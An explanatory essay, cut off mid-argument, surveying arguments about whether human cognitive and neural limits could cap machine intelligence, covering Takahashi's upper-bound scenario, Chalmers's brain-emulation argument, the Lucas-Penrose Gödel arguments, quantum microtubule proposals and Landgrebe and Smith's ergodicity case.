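# Could the limits of human minds and brains limit artificial intelligence?

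## What it would mean for human limits to bound machines

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that do what people do by thinking, such as calculating, planning or holding a conversation. People design these machines, and much of what the machines learn comes from things people have written, said or done, so human limits might also limit the machines. Philosophers, neuroscientists and engineers have proposed several very different reasons why this might be so. Some concern the brain, which may work in a way that no computer can copy, or that would take too many resources to copy. Others concern people as engineers or teachers, who may be unable to produce anything more capable than themselves.

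Koichi Takahashi, who works at the Japanese research institute RIKEN and at Keio University, calls this possibility the upper-bound scenario. It is one of four long-run futures of AI described in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (Takahashi, 2018), a paper he first presented in Japanese. In this scenario, the cognitive abilities of machines designed by people, and of those machines' "descendants", stay inherently below human level. Without the descendants, the definition would still allow people to build a machine below human level that builds a better one, and so on until the machines surpass people.

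In the English version, under the same title, Takahashi (2023) also describes the scenario as one in which machines meet a fundamental upper limit and never become able to operate without human instructions. The two descriptions cover different futures. A program that outperformed every scientist but could do nothing without orders would fit the description about instructions but not the one about level. A group of self-directing machines with low intelligence would fit only the description about level, and Takahashi's classification allows for such a group under another heading. The description about level bears more directly on human limits because it compares machines with people.

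Takahashi does not estimate the probability of the scenario, but he thinks it depends on autonomy. He ties autonomy to versatility, the ability to cope with a wide range of situations, including exceptions and changes in the surroundings. He argues that a versatile machine is physically possible, if one accepts that a system computationally identical to the connections in a human brain would have the same abilities. He leaves open whether anyone can develop such a machine at a realistic cost, and how much human versatility depends on having a body and acting in a world. If direct design fails, people might still build a machine that is less able than they are but can improve its own structure. The upper-bound scenario comes true only if both approaches fail.

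On this account, self-improvement depends on whether an intelligent system divides into parts that a designer can improve separately. Ten parts with ten candidate designs each make ten billion possible systems, but if the parts barely affect one another, the designer can find the best version of each with a hundred tests. Takahashi notes that nobody had yet tested whether a human-level system can be divided this way.

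He also assumes that, given enough resources, someone will develop any technology that the laws of physics allow. On this assumption, if people find intelligence hard to understand, research only takes longer and costs more. A sceptic who thinks that no amount of research would be enough is rejecting the assumption, and needs to give their own argument.

### Four routes from a human limit to a machine limit

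An argument that a human limit also limits machines needs a premise connecting the two. Four such premises recur.

The most direct possibility is that the brain does something machines cannot do. Some ability would have to depend on a process in living tissue, and machines would have to be unable to carry out that process or any substitute for it. Brette, in *‘The Brain, In Theory,’ an excerpt*, disputes the description of the brain as a "biological computer" and asks whether it makes sense to call a brain programmable. If he is right, brains and computers work differently, but computers might still reach the same results in their own way.

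Even if a machine could do everything the brain does, matching it might take more computation, energy or research than anyone will pay for. Whether it does depends on the cheapest design that works, which nobody knows in advance. A faithful copy of the brain could be too expensive even if a cruder machine with the same abilities were affordable.

The obstacle may instead be designers' limited understanding. According to this argument, people cannot design what they do not understand, and they do not understand how human intelligence works, so they cannot design its equal. A stronger version adds that they never will understand it, perhaps because no mind can grasp something as complicated as itself. Research could remove the obstacle only in the weaker version. Both versions depend on what "understand" means, which might be knowing the brain in detail or only knowing some way to produce human-level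 intelligence.

Last, people may be unable to teach what they cannot do. A machine that learns by copying human work would seem unable to surpass the best of that work. Something similar happens when machines teach machines. The *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), compiled by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, describes "distillation", in which a "student" model learns from the outputs of a "teacher" model. It notes that the student, if left as it is, usually remains less powerful. This is only a tendency, and it applies to learners that copy and then stop, so it leaves open what happens when a learner also practices or has several teachers.

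A limit of the brain bounds machines only if at least one of these connections holds. None directly links machines to the limits of human working memory, the small store in which people keep whatever they are thinking about at the moment. Most people lose track after a handful of unrelated items, while a cheap phone holds billions of characters. The four arguments don't apply to the phone's storage because it needs no special property of brain tissue, costs little, is thoroughly understood by engineers, and doesn't depend on human teaching. Weak working memory could still limit machines indirectly, by limiting the people who design them. If engineers could understand only what they can hold in mind at once, a system as complicated as a mind might be beyond them. Engineers get around this by writing things down and dividing a system into parts, so the concern depends on Takahashi's untested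 hypothesis about whether intelligence can be divided that way.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith applies similar reasoning to the brain's physical constraints. He writes that the brain has about 100 billion neurons, or nerve cells, and between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion synapses, the junctions through which one neuron affects another. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, and their signals travel at most a few hundred metres a second. The brain runs on about 20 watts and has to fit inside a skull. Computers need not share these limits. A 2-gigahertz processor's clock ticks about ten million times faster than a neuron can fire, optical signals travel about a million times faster than nerve signals, and a supercomputer can fill a warehouse.

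Carlsmith concludes that systems free of these constraints could very likely learn and reason much better than people. The figures alone are not enough to establish this, because a fast machine still needs a good program, and whether anyone can produce one is the point in dispute. He also notes that ability varies widely among people and between species, and that machines already approach or exceed people at calculation, games and image recognition. This evidence counts against the idea that human ability is a natural maximum, but it does not settle how hard it would be to build better systems.

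### Kinds of bound

A bound is a level of performance that machines cannot exceed, and there is more than one kind. A bound in principle is set by logic, mathematics or physics, and no effort could remove it. Takahashi gives the example that erasing one bit of information at room temperature must release at least 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat, which limits how much ordinary digital computation a given supply of energy can support. (Forms of computation that erase nothing escape this limit.) The limit is far from human level. Takahashi puts the unavoidable loss at roughly 10⁻¹⁸ joules per arithmetic operation, though his own inputs give something nearer 10⁻¹⁹. He credits the brain with about 10¹⁶ calculations a second on about 10 watts, or 10⁻¹⁵ joules each. On these figures, physics allows a machine a thousand times more energy-efficient than the brain. Anyone who argues that machines must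 stay below human level therefore has to find a bound in principle that is no higher than that level.

A practical bound comes from cost, time, data or knowledge. Someone could in theory overcome it, although perhaps nobody ever will. The upper-bound scenario doesn't fit clearly into either kind, because Takahashi defines the limit as inherent, but the factors he says would decide the matter include whether development is affordable.

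A delay is a shortfall that ends when somebody supplies a missing piece, and until then it can look just like a bound. Powered flight was delayed in this way. In a lecture reproduced in HackerNoon's *Some Aeronautical Experiments*, Wilbur Wright said that people already knew how to build wings that would carry an engine and its engineer, and engines light and strong enough to drive them. In 1893 an 8,000-pound machine had lifted itself from the ground, but it failed because its operators could not balance and steer it. Nearly ten years later that problem remained, and Wright thought every other difficulty was minor. The Wright brothers made the first powered flight on 17 December 1903, according to Today in Science History. The decade of failure at steering had been poor evidence that nobody could ever steer. Some failures do last, but the length of a failure alone does not show whether it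 will.

Bounds also differ in scope. A machine might lack one faculty, meaning a general mental ability such as planning or controlling movement, and still outperform people overall because it makes up the loss elsewhere or because few tasks require that faculty. But one missing faculty can also hold back nearly everything else. Establishing an overall bound therefore requires showing both that machines will never have some ability and how much else depends on it.

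All of this concerns performance, which an observer can measure, and not whether the machine has conscious experience. A philosopher may hold that no computer will ever feel pain and still expect computers to diagnose the causes of pain better than doctors do. A lack of conscious experience would limit a machine's performance only if some task could not be done well without it.

### A calculator and an aircraft

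A pocket calculator multiplies eight-digit numbers faster and more reliably than the people who designed it, which refutes the sweeping principle that nothing can exceed its maker. Its designers did not need to know how the brain does sums, because they knew the rules of multiplication and could check the answers. Nobody can write down comparable rules for recognising a face, so the calculator proves little beyond arithmetic and does not refute narrower principles about understanding and teaching. It is superior in only one narrow skill, and its success gives no reason to think that it experiences the sum.

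Comparing an aircraft with a bird is harder, because the answer changes with the measure. AI Impacts (2020), a research project that compares engineers with evolution as a guide to what AI may achieve, looked at the energy efficiency of two animals and ten machines. On mass times distance per joule, the solar-powered Airbus Zephyr S scored 111.7, against an average estimate of 2.2 for the wandering albatross, the better of the two animals. If mass is ignored, the monarch butterfly travels about 200 times as far as the Zephyr on the same energy. Until AI Impacts added the Zephyr in October 2022, the albatross led every aircraft in the table on the first measure, so a reader could easily have mistaken a gap in the sample for a limit of engineering. AI Impacts calls the evidence weak, since the sample is small and neither evolution nor engineers aimed purely at either measure.

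Birds also have abilities that small aircraft lack. Penn, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *A wind-tunnel gust generator for soaring birds and small UAVs*, describe small drones that cannot hold a steady path in gusts that birds of similar size seem to handle easily. A hovering kestrel can keep its head within 6 millimetres of a fixed point. How birds manage this is still poorly understood, so Penn and colleagues built an apparatus that exposes trained kestrels to repeatable gusts. *Crash-perching on vertical poles with a hugging-wing robot* notes that winged drones are also worse than winged animals at landing or perching on complex structures.

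Yet airliners carry hundreds of people across oceans, which no bird will ever do. The shortfall in gusts affects one ability of small drones and does not bound machine flight as a whole. It may well be temporary, and engineers are studying kestrels in the hope of overcoming it. People built airliners without understanding how birds handle gusts, but that ignorance may be part of the reason small drones still handle them worse than birds do.

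### How present-day AI systems work

Most current arguments about AI concern artificial neural networks, which are loosely based on the brain. A neuron in the brain receives signals from other neurons through synapses and fires when the combined input is strong enough. An artificial neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds the results to a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a simple function. With inputs of 2 and 3, weights of 0.5 and −1, and a bias of 4, the total is 1 − 3 + 4 = 2. A common choice of function leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so this neuron's output is 2.

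A network connects many such units, usually in layers. Its weights and biases are its parameters, which USCC defines as the learned numerical values that determine how a model processes inputs and generates outputs. A weight is loosely analogous to the strength of a synapse, but a parameter count does not translate directly into a synapse count.

Developers set a network's parameters through training rather than by hand, a process Psychiatric Times (2026) outlines. The network makes a prediction, and a loss function measures how far it is from the true value. A procedure called backpropagation then works back through the network to calculate how each weight should change. In the simplest version, the new weight equals the old weight minus a small step size times the slope of the loss. After many repetitions the network predicts well, but its developers may have little idea how the finished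 set of numbers does so. This is one reason to use the words "design" and "understanding" carefully in arguments about AI.

A language model is a network that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. In USCC's example, "unbelievable" might divide into "un", "believe" and "able". The model writes by predicting one token after another. People wrote most of the text that such models first learned from, so the argument about teaching applies more clearly to language models than to a calculator.

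The usual unit of computation is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. FLOP/s is the number of these operations performed per second. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) compares the amount of computation to a stock and the rate to a flow. A machine that performs one petaFLOP (10¹⁵ operations) every second performs 86,400 petaFLOP in a day. The largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. At the 10¹⁶ calculations a second that Takahashi attributes to the brain, that much computation would take about 300 years. The comparison is crude, because nobody knows how many arithmetic operations a second of thought is equivalent to.

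Evidence about what these systems can do comes largely from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems that researchers use to compare them. USCC warns that a high score does not always carry over to real use, and that narrow, flawed or easily gamed tests can overstate a model's performance. "Human level" on a benchmark also depends on who took the test. A system that beats the average volunteer may still lose to the best specialist, so anyone claiming that machines must stop at human level has to specify which people and which task they mean.

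## Whether the brain does anything a machine could not

If some human ability depends on a brain process that machines can neither carry out nor substitute for, then machines could not have that ability, even in principle. The standard argument against this possibility concerns brain emulation, and the best-developed argument for it starts from a theorem about the limits of mathematical proof.

### The emulation argument

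The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, argues that people will be able to build human-level AI because they will be able to emulate a brain. By emulation he means a simulation of the brain's internal processes detailed enough to reproduce approximate patterns of behaviour. He has three premises:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
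3. If people emulate this machine, there will be AI.

He concludes that there will be AI before long, absent defeaters. "AI" here means a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "before long" means within centuries. A defeater is anything that stops people from using a capacity they have, such as a nuclear war, a loss of interest or a ban.

In the first premise, "machine" means any complex system whose parts obey laws and interact lawfully. Every other organ of the body seems to be a machine in this sense. Calling the brain a machine is a weaker claim than calling it a computer, so a reader can accept the premise and still agree with Brette that "biological computer" is a poor description. The people who must reject the premise are Cartesian dualists, who hold that a nonphysical mind acts on the brain and changes what it does. Chalmers has some sympathy for dualism about consciousness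 but sees little evidence for this strong form, though he does not regard the matter as entirely settled. He adds that even if it were true, people might find a way to emulate or create the nonphysical part.

Most of the disagreement is about whether people could ever emulate a brain. Chalmers argues that a computer can simulate physical processes at the smallest scale as closely as anyone likes (a relative of the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle), and that simulating all of a brain's smallest processes would emulate the brain. Lucas, Penrose and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus all deny that a computer could do this. An essay in The New Atlantis raises the more practical difficulty that people must know which of a brain's physical properties they can leave out before they can emulate it. Simulating every particle would avoid that question but take an absurd amount of computing power. So the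 best argument that emulation is possible in principle gives no reason to think it is practical, and any practical version depends on neuroscience that nobody has yet done.

Arkady Plotnitsky, a critic from cultural studies, made a similar point: the brain may be too complex for anyone to emulate in the time allowed. Chalmers answers with a timetable in his reply to 26 commentaries, also called *The Singularity*. He expects that by the end of this century people will simulate individual cells, their connections and the way these change. He allows a second century for whatever else matters inside neurons and in the brain's overall layout, and a third for the body and its surroundings. He admits that these are rough guesses. Because his argument allows centuries for emulation, doubting that it will happen by 2060 does not contradict the argument.

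The last premise is close to true by definition. If an emulation does roughly what a person would do, and intelligence depends on what a system does, then the emulation is intelligent. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block object that it might still have no mind, but Chalmers avoids this objection by measuring intelligence wholly through behaviour, which is also the right measure for a bound on performance. The word "approximate" is more questionable, because an emulation could reproduce someone's walk and small talk and still be hopeless at the mathematics that person does for a living. The premise holds only if the approximation is good enough for the ability in question.

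The conclusion leaves almost entirely open what resources human-level AI would require. Chalmers notes that a shortage of resources could count either as a defeater, which would leave the argument intact, or as a sign that people never had the capacity, which would refute a premise. He says the choice doesn't matter for his purposes, but it matters here because a permanent shortage would be a practical limit. In 2010 he also gave estimates that don't follow from the emulation argument: he wrote that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, and he put its chance of arriving before 2100 at more than one half.

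Chalmers gives a second argument for the same conclusion. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom objected that this success may have been luck. Intelligence may evolve on hardly any planets, and anyone who asks how hard it is to produce must live on one where it did. Human existence would then be very weak evidence about how hard the task is. Chalmers still thinks the evolutionary argument is worth taking seriously, but after this objection he made it secondary to the emulation argument.

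### Going beyond human level

An emulated brain would be about as intelligent as the person whose brain it was, and a more faithful emulation would only resemble that person more closely. Chalmers concedes that emulation is not an "extendible method", his term for a method that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. A sceptic could therefore accept the whole argument and still hold that machines will never exceed human intelligence. Chalmers replies that emulations could run on faster hardware or work in large groups, and that researchers could experiment on them and learn how to build something better. He also expects machine learning, if it reaches human level at all, to be extendible.

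Chalmers gives a separate reason for doubting that human intelligence is a natural stopping point. Physics and the theory of computation may well limit how intelligent anything can be, but he thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently reached that limit. This argument fits with Carlsmith's figures on speed and Takahashi's on energy, although neither speed nor efficiency is the same as intelligence.

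The argument is good against a limit set by physics, which could lie anywhere, but much weaker against a limit set by the designer. If no mind could design anything better than itself, human designers would be stuck at human level, and that would not be a coincidence. Chalmers lists this possibility as "failure of takeoff" and answers that people seem able to emulate physical systems such as brains and then improve on them. His case against a designer's limit is therefore no stronger than his case for emulation.

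Chalmers also lists diminishing returns as an obstacle. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at designing machines would design a still better one, and so on, producing an "intelligence explosion". This requires a gain in intelligence to bring at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis and thinks denying it is the most promising way to resist the argument. If it fails, a system 10% more intelligent than people might build one 5% better than itself, which builds one 2.5% better again, with the gain halving each time. The systems would keep improving, but none would be more than about 21% more intelligent than people.

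Diminishing returns of that kind would stop the explosion but still leave machines above human level, so they do not support the upper-bound scenario. Chalmers doubts that returns diminish so fast, because Alan Turing's ability led to the computer, while an average person's would have led to nothing important. This is thin evidence for a general law, since it is a single example and many other people helped develop the computer. In his later reply, Chalmers says he has no conclusive argument for intelligence far beyond the human level, but points out that speed alone would make machines much more capable. A machine no cleverer than the physicists of the Manhattan Project, but able to do their five years of work in a second, would outperform any human institution.

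Chalmers's remaining obstacles are less like limits. Machines might become ever better programmers without becoming much better at science or diplomacy, if these abilities turn out not to improve together. People, or the machines themselves, might also decide not to build successors. Chalmers considers a lack of motivation the most likely thing to prevent an intelligence explosion, but choosing not to build such machines would not show that they are impossible to build.

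### Gödel's theorem and the mathematician

The case for a real difference between minds and machines draws on mathematical logic. A formal system is a set of starting assumptions, or axioms, and rules for deriving further statements, all specified so exactly that a computer could check any proof. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel published his first incompleteness theorem. In its modern form, the theorem is that any consistent formal system capable of simple arithmetic is incomplete, meaning that there are statements about whole numbers it can neither prove nor disprove.

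Gödel gave every formula and proof in the system, F, a number, so that "this is a proof of that" became a relation between numbers that can be expressed and checked in F. He then constructed a statement, G, that is true exactly when F contains no proof of G. If F proved G, that proof could be checked in F, so F would also prove that G has a proof. This is the negation of G, so F would be inconsistent. A consistent F therefore contains no proof of G, which makes G true.

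Most of this reasoning can be formalized within F, so F can prove "if F is consistent, then G". If F could also prove that it was consistent, it could prove G, which is impossible. Therefore no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second theorem.

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, took these results to show that minds are not machines. His argument runs as follows:

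1. A machine has a finite number of types of operation and a finite number of built-in assumptions, so whatever arithmetic it can produce as true corresponds to the theorems of some formal system.
2. If that system is consistent and can do simple arithmetic, it has a Gödel sentence, which the machine cannot produce as true.
3. A human being can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that the sentence is true.
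4. So there is something the human mind can do and the machine cannot.
5. This holds for any machine anyone cares to specify, so no machine can do everything a mind can.

Lucas accepts that the missing sentence can be added to the machine's axioms, but the result is a new machine with its own Gödel sentence. Building in a procedure that keeps adding such sentences forever doesn't help either, because the procedure is itself a definite rule, and the enlarged system still has a Gödel sentence. Turing had objected that beating one machine in this way does not mean beating all machines at once. Lucas replied that he didn't need to beat them all at once, because anyone who believes that the mind is a machine must at some point say which machine, and he can then find the sentence it cannot produce.

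According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*, the argument, if it works, refutes the view that the human mind is a computer and the view that people could even in principle build a machine with all the cognitive abilities of humans.

### Can people know that they are consistent?

The weak step is the claim that a person can see that the machine's Gödel sentence is true. Gödel's reasoning shows only that the sentence is true if the system is consistent, and the machine can prove that too. To do better, the person must know that the system is consistent. It may be reasonable to claim this knowledge for a textbook's short list of axioms, but the claim is harder to defend for a system that captures everything a mathematician could ever prove. Chalmers (1995) remarks in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* that such a system might be as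 complicated as the brain itself, and that there is no reason to expect people to be able to judge its consistency by looking at it. If people were machines, we would expect them to have this limitation.

Lucas spent much of his paper on this difficulty. He argues that people can know they are consistent even if they cannot prove it formally. Gödel's second theorem rules out a proof inside the system, but it does not rule out informal arguments, and Lucas gives several. Every statement follows from a contradiction, so a truly inconsistent reasoner would be willing to assert anything, and he points out that people are not. He adds that people treat the contradictions they find as mistakes and correct them, and that they must assume they are consistent if thinking is to be possible.

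These considerations show that people try to be consistent, but it is less clear that they succeed. Lucas mentions that the intuitive theory of sets, which mathematicians had taken for granted, turned out to contain contradictions, and he allows that arithmetic could conceivably turn out the same way. Repairing contradictions when they turn up is a fine policy, but a machine could follow it too. *Goedel's Incompleteness Theorem* (2021) makes a related point about ordinary mathematics, where part of the work is choosing what to assume. People make these choices informally and sometimes get them wrong, and nothing in Gödel's result prevents a machine from doing the same.

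*Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems* (2022) recounts a similar suggestion by Turing, who thought the obvious way around Gödel's theorem was to stop expecting an intelligent machine to be consistent. Such a machine need not have faulty hardware. A neural network can multiply its weights correctly and still output a false statement about prime numbers, because nothing in the multiplication guarantees that its statements agree with one another. Its assertions then do not form a consistent formal system, so Lucas's argument does not apply to them. Lucas would answer that a machine that corrects its mistakes still has a consistent underlying system, and that this system has a Gödel sentence. That may be true, but someone would then have to identify the system and know that it is consistent, which is the original difficulty.

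### Penrose's second argument

Penrose, in his 1994 book *Shadows of the Mind*, tried to do without the claim that people can inspect a system and see that it is consistent. Chalmers thought this version much better than the earlier ones and complained that Penrose had buried it at the back of a chapter. It uses the notion of soundness: a sound system proves only true statements. In outline:

1. Suppose that F captures every method of proof available to a certain mathematician.
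2. Her methods are sound, so F is sound. So is the slightly larger system F′, which consists of F and the extra assumption "I am F".
3. The Gödel sentence of F′ must therefore be true.
4. F′ cannot prove that sentence.
5. But the mathematician has just worked out that it is true, using only her own methods and the assumption that she is F, and those are precisely the resources of F′.

The result is a contradiction, so Penrose concludes that F did not capture her methods. F could have been any formal system, so no formal system captures them.

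Chalmers suspected that the problem lay elsewhere, in the assumption that the mathematician knows with certainty that her methods are sound. Using an idea of Daryl McCullough's, he showed that this assumption leads to a contradiction whether the reasoner is a person or a computer. The argument concerns a reasoner who can do arithmetic, knows that she can draw simple inferences, and knows what she believes. For such a reasoner, one can construct a sentence H that amounts to "I do not believe H". If she believed H, she would also believe that she believed it, and so would contradict herself. She can work this out, so she knows that if she is consistent, she does not believe H. Since she is certain that she is consistent, she concludes that she does not believe H. But that conclusion is H itself, so she now believes H and has contradicted herself. On Chalmers's view, people may well be sound,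 but they cannot know it for certain.

Penrose (1996) replied that this proves too much, because mathematicians do trust their methods of proof and would have no use for a proof that failed to produce belief. He therefore considers only claims that a particular computation will never halt. One example is the claim that a program searching for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes will never stop. Nobody knows whether that claim is true, but it has the right form. The Gödel sentences that his argument uses also have this form, but H generally does not. Penrose describes an imaginary reasoner that judges only claims of this kind and is always right about them. Such a reasoner can believe in its own soundness without contradiction.

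The example shows that trusting oneself is not always paradoxical. But Penrose notes that his imaginary reasoner is not a computer, and it could not be one, because no program can decide all such claims correctly. If the reasoner were a computer, Gödel's second theorem would rule out even this restricted kind of certainty. The argument therefore depends on whether human mathematicians have this certainty, and anyone who thinks mathematicians are computers will say they do not. Penrose considers an idealised mathematician who makes no slips, but that doesn't help, because the two sides also disagree about whether the idealised mathematician has this certainty.

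According to *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019), most philosophers and logicians do not find the arguments of Lucas and Penrose fully convincing, but they disagree about what is wrong with them, so some caution is warranted about any single diagnosis, including the one above. The philosopher Peter Koellner, cited in *Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems*, thinks the problems with Penrose's argument probably cannot be resolved even if we assume that people are sound.

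Gödel himself concluded more cautiously that either the human mind surpasses every machine in mathematics, or there are mathematical problems that no human could ever solve. He leaned towards the first option, but *The Code of Mathematics* (2018) reports that he took seriously the possibility that the brain is equivalent to a computing machine that does not fully understand its own functioning. In that case, incompleteness would limit people and machines alike, and would give no reason to rank machines below people.

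### Quantum processes in neurons

Penrose accepts that the brain is a physical system. If it does something no computation can do, physics must contain a process that no computation can reproduce, and he has looked for one in quantum mechanics. A quantum system can be in a superposition, a combination of several states at once, until it settles into one of them. Ordinary quantum effects would not be enough, because a conventional computer can simulate them, though often very slowly. He needs the settling to follow an undiscovered law that no program could imitate, and he connects this law with gravity. With Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthesiologist, he proposed that the process takes place in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside neurons and other cells. The philosophers Rick Grush and Patricia Churchland criticized the proposal, and Penrose replied on the logic and physics and Hameroff on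 the biology.

The main physical objection is that superpositions are fragile, and in a warm, wet brain, collisions with surrounding molecules destroy them. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that they would last between 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹³ seconds in neurons and microtubules, whereas the brain events that matter for thought take between a thousandth and a tenth of a second. Even his longest figure is ten billion times too short. Scott Hagan, Hameroff and Jack Tuszynski replied in 2002 that Tegmark had modelled a different kind of superposition from the one they proposed. Their own calculation gave 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds. That is still too short, so they had to suppose that gel and ordered water around the microtubules provide extra shielding.

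Experiments have so far tested the idea only indirectly. In 2024 Sana Khan, Michael Wiest and colleagues gave rats epothilone B, a drug that stabilises microtubules, and then an anaesthetic gas. The treated rats took about 69 seconds longer to lose consciousness. This suggests that anaesthetics act partly on microtubules, as Hameroff has long maintained. It doesn't show that microtubules hold superpositions, since a drug that stiffens part of a cell could affect anaesthesia without them. Even finding a long-lived superposition would not show that the brain carries out a process no computer could simulate.

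Chalmers points out that even if Penrose is right about all of this, people could build machines that use the same process. Chalmers's argument doesn't require AI to be a computer, and Penrose's own theory treats the brain as a mechanism. The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord has argued that a computer could never create anything with more than a computer's powers. Chalmers answers that this holds only for a computer confined to digital inputs and outputs. A computer that could handle physical materials might build a device that uses the process, as a person with a laboratory might.

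A non-computable process in the brain would therefore limit digital computers, but not necessarily other machines. It could still limit AI in practice. If matching people required manufacturing something like living neurons and keeping their quantum superpositions intact, it might always be too expensive.

### What this would mean for machines in mathematics

Even if Lucas's argument is sound, it implies little about how well machines can perform. It says that for each consistent machine there is at least one true statement that the machine will never produce. Lucas accepts that machines may outdo human minds in nearly every other respect, and he calls the question they cannot answer niggling, even trivial. He is asking whether minds and machines are the same, and one difference is enough to show that they are not. A machine could win every mathematical competition and settle every famous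 conjecture and still be unable to prove such a statement. The statement would also be of little use for testing a sizeable machine, because to recognise it as true a person would have to know the machine's entire program and know that the machine was consistent.

A bolder claim is that ordinary mathematical insight, the kind used to find a new proof, already draws on a non-computable process. If so, we should expect digital computers to stall at research mathematics, and recent machine results in the subject are direct evidence on whether they do. Gödel's theorem does not support this claim, because it concerns what a system can never prove, and most of what mathematicians prove follows from standard axioms that a computer can use just as well.

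A record of human achievement could not prove Lucas right either, because all the mathematics that people have written down is finite, and for any finite list of correct answers there is a program that prints it. Such a program might be useless, and a good one might be extremely hard to find, but that difficulty comes from search and learning, which incompleteness does not affect.

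## Whether human behaviour can be modelled or learned from data

Even if a computer could imitate everything the brain does, engineers would still need to produce the right program. They could work out how people function and describe it mathematically, or train a machine on examples of what people do. Some sceptics accept that the mind is entirely physical but still expect engineers to fail. Two of them think human beings belong to a class of systems that mathematics cannot model. Another group accepts that thinking is a form of computation but claims to have proved that learning it from examples would take far too long.

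### Systems without equations

Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine that matches human general intelligence, is mathematically impossible. The paper defends the thesis of their 2022 book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. Both authors are strict materialists, and their argument, unlike Penrose's, does not rely on an undiscovered physical process in the brain.

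They distinguish logic systems from complex systems. Explicit equations capture the behaviour of a logic system, such as a clock or a microchip. A complex system has parts that depend on one another, never settles into equilibrium because energy keeps flowing through it, and reacts differently in different contexts. The range of states it can be in also changes as it develops. A conversation between two people is complex in this sense, whereas a chip with billions of transistors is only complicated.

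Landgrebe and Smith (2023) argue in *Why machines do not understand* that every algorithm a computer runs implements a mathematical model, so no amount of computing power will reproduce what a system does if nobody can construct an adequate model of it. In their view, human beings are complex systems, as are the societies and natural surroundings in which they act, so a program can copy them only in part, much as a weather forecast imitates some of what the weather does. They don't think a partial copy of a brain would be good enough, because even a partial disturbance of the brain, such as intoxication, impairs the way it works.

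### A gamble that pays on average and ruins the player

The formal part of the case concerns ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average over a single, long enough history is the same as the average across all possible histories. In symbols, (X₁ + X₂ + … + Xₙ)/n approaches E[X] as n grows, where the Xs are successive measurements of one history and E[X] is the average across all of them. Landgrebe and Smith give the example of a bottle of water at perfect rest. Over a long period, each molecule is equally likely to be anywhere in the bottle, so a record of one molecule's movements gives the same picture as a snapshot of them all. When the bottle is heated or shaken, the two no longer match.

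They borrow a non-ergodic example from the physicist Ole Peters. A player starts with $100 and tosses a fair coin every round. Heads multiplies their wealth by 1.5, and tails multiplies it by 0.6. The average multiplier is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, so the average wealth of a large group of players grows by 5% a round.

A typical player gets about as many heads as tails. One head and one tail together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, a loss of about 5% per round (√0.9 ≈ 0.949). After two rounds the four equally likely results are $225, $90, $90 and $36. Their average is $110.25, but three players in four have lost money. After 100 rounds the average across all possible players is about $13,150, while a player with 50 heads and 50 tails has 52 cents. A few very lucky players keep the average up, so most players who rely on it to predict their own wealth will lose money.

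### From a changing world to a failing machine

Developers train a network by reducing its average loss on a set of examples, but their goal is a low loss on the cases it will handle later. Success on the examples is a reliable guide to later success if the examples and the later cases come from the same distribution, meaning that each kind of case is as likely to turn up later as it was in training. A network that learned to price houses from sales during a boom may do badly after a crash, however well it did on those sales.

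Landgrebe and Smith argue that people and their surroundings are non-ergodic, so a machine will always meet some situations that its training data did not represent, and an excellent test score does not guarantee that it will handle them well. One of their main examples is conversation, in which each remark changes the context and the speakers' intentions shift.

But a machine can succeed in a new situation without a guarantee that it will. Someone who learned to drive in Ohio has no statistical guarantee of coping with traffic in Naples, yet most such drivers would probably manage. The claim that machines must fail in new situations depends on the further premise that nothing they learned in the old ones carries over.

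Non-ergodicity doesn't establish that premise. In the coin gamble, wealth is non-ergodic, but it is built from ergodic multipliers. A program that watched one player for a few hundred rounds would learn that the multiplier is 1.5 about half the time and 0.6 otherwise, and could work out the game's other important properties from this, including that most players lose. A process is also non-ergodic if somebody secretly picks one of two differently loaded coins and tosses it forever, because the long-run average depends on which coin was picked. Yet anyone who has seen the first thousand tosses can predict the rest about as well as possible.

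Landgrebe and Smith say that the gamble does not generalise to real complex systems, which they think lack recurrent patterns of this sort. The gamble therefore only illustrates a definition, and the important claim, that human behaviour has too few recurrent patterns to learn from, needs separate evidence. Some human behaviour clearly has such patterns. For example, Landgrebe and Smith accept that language models have learned mostly correct syntax.

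People face the same difficulty as machines, because each person learns from a single history in a world that changes and never repeats itself exactly. Landgrebe and Smith agree, and they define intelligence as the ability to respond adequately to such a world without preparation. The brain is therefore a physical system that can cope with non-ergodic surroundings after limited experience, without a mathematical model that predicts them. Landgrebe and Smith would answer that a brain does not need such a model because it is not a computer, whereas a machine has nothing else to rely on. This may be right, but it is a claim about what trained networks can learn, and the mathematics of ergodicity does not establish it.

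### Whether a machine needs a model of a person

Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, reviewed the book and took its argument apart premise by premise. Rapaport is a computer scientist and philosopher at the University at Buffalo, where Smith also works. In shortened form, the argument he finds is this:

1. The human brain is a complex system.
2. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain in software.
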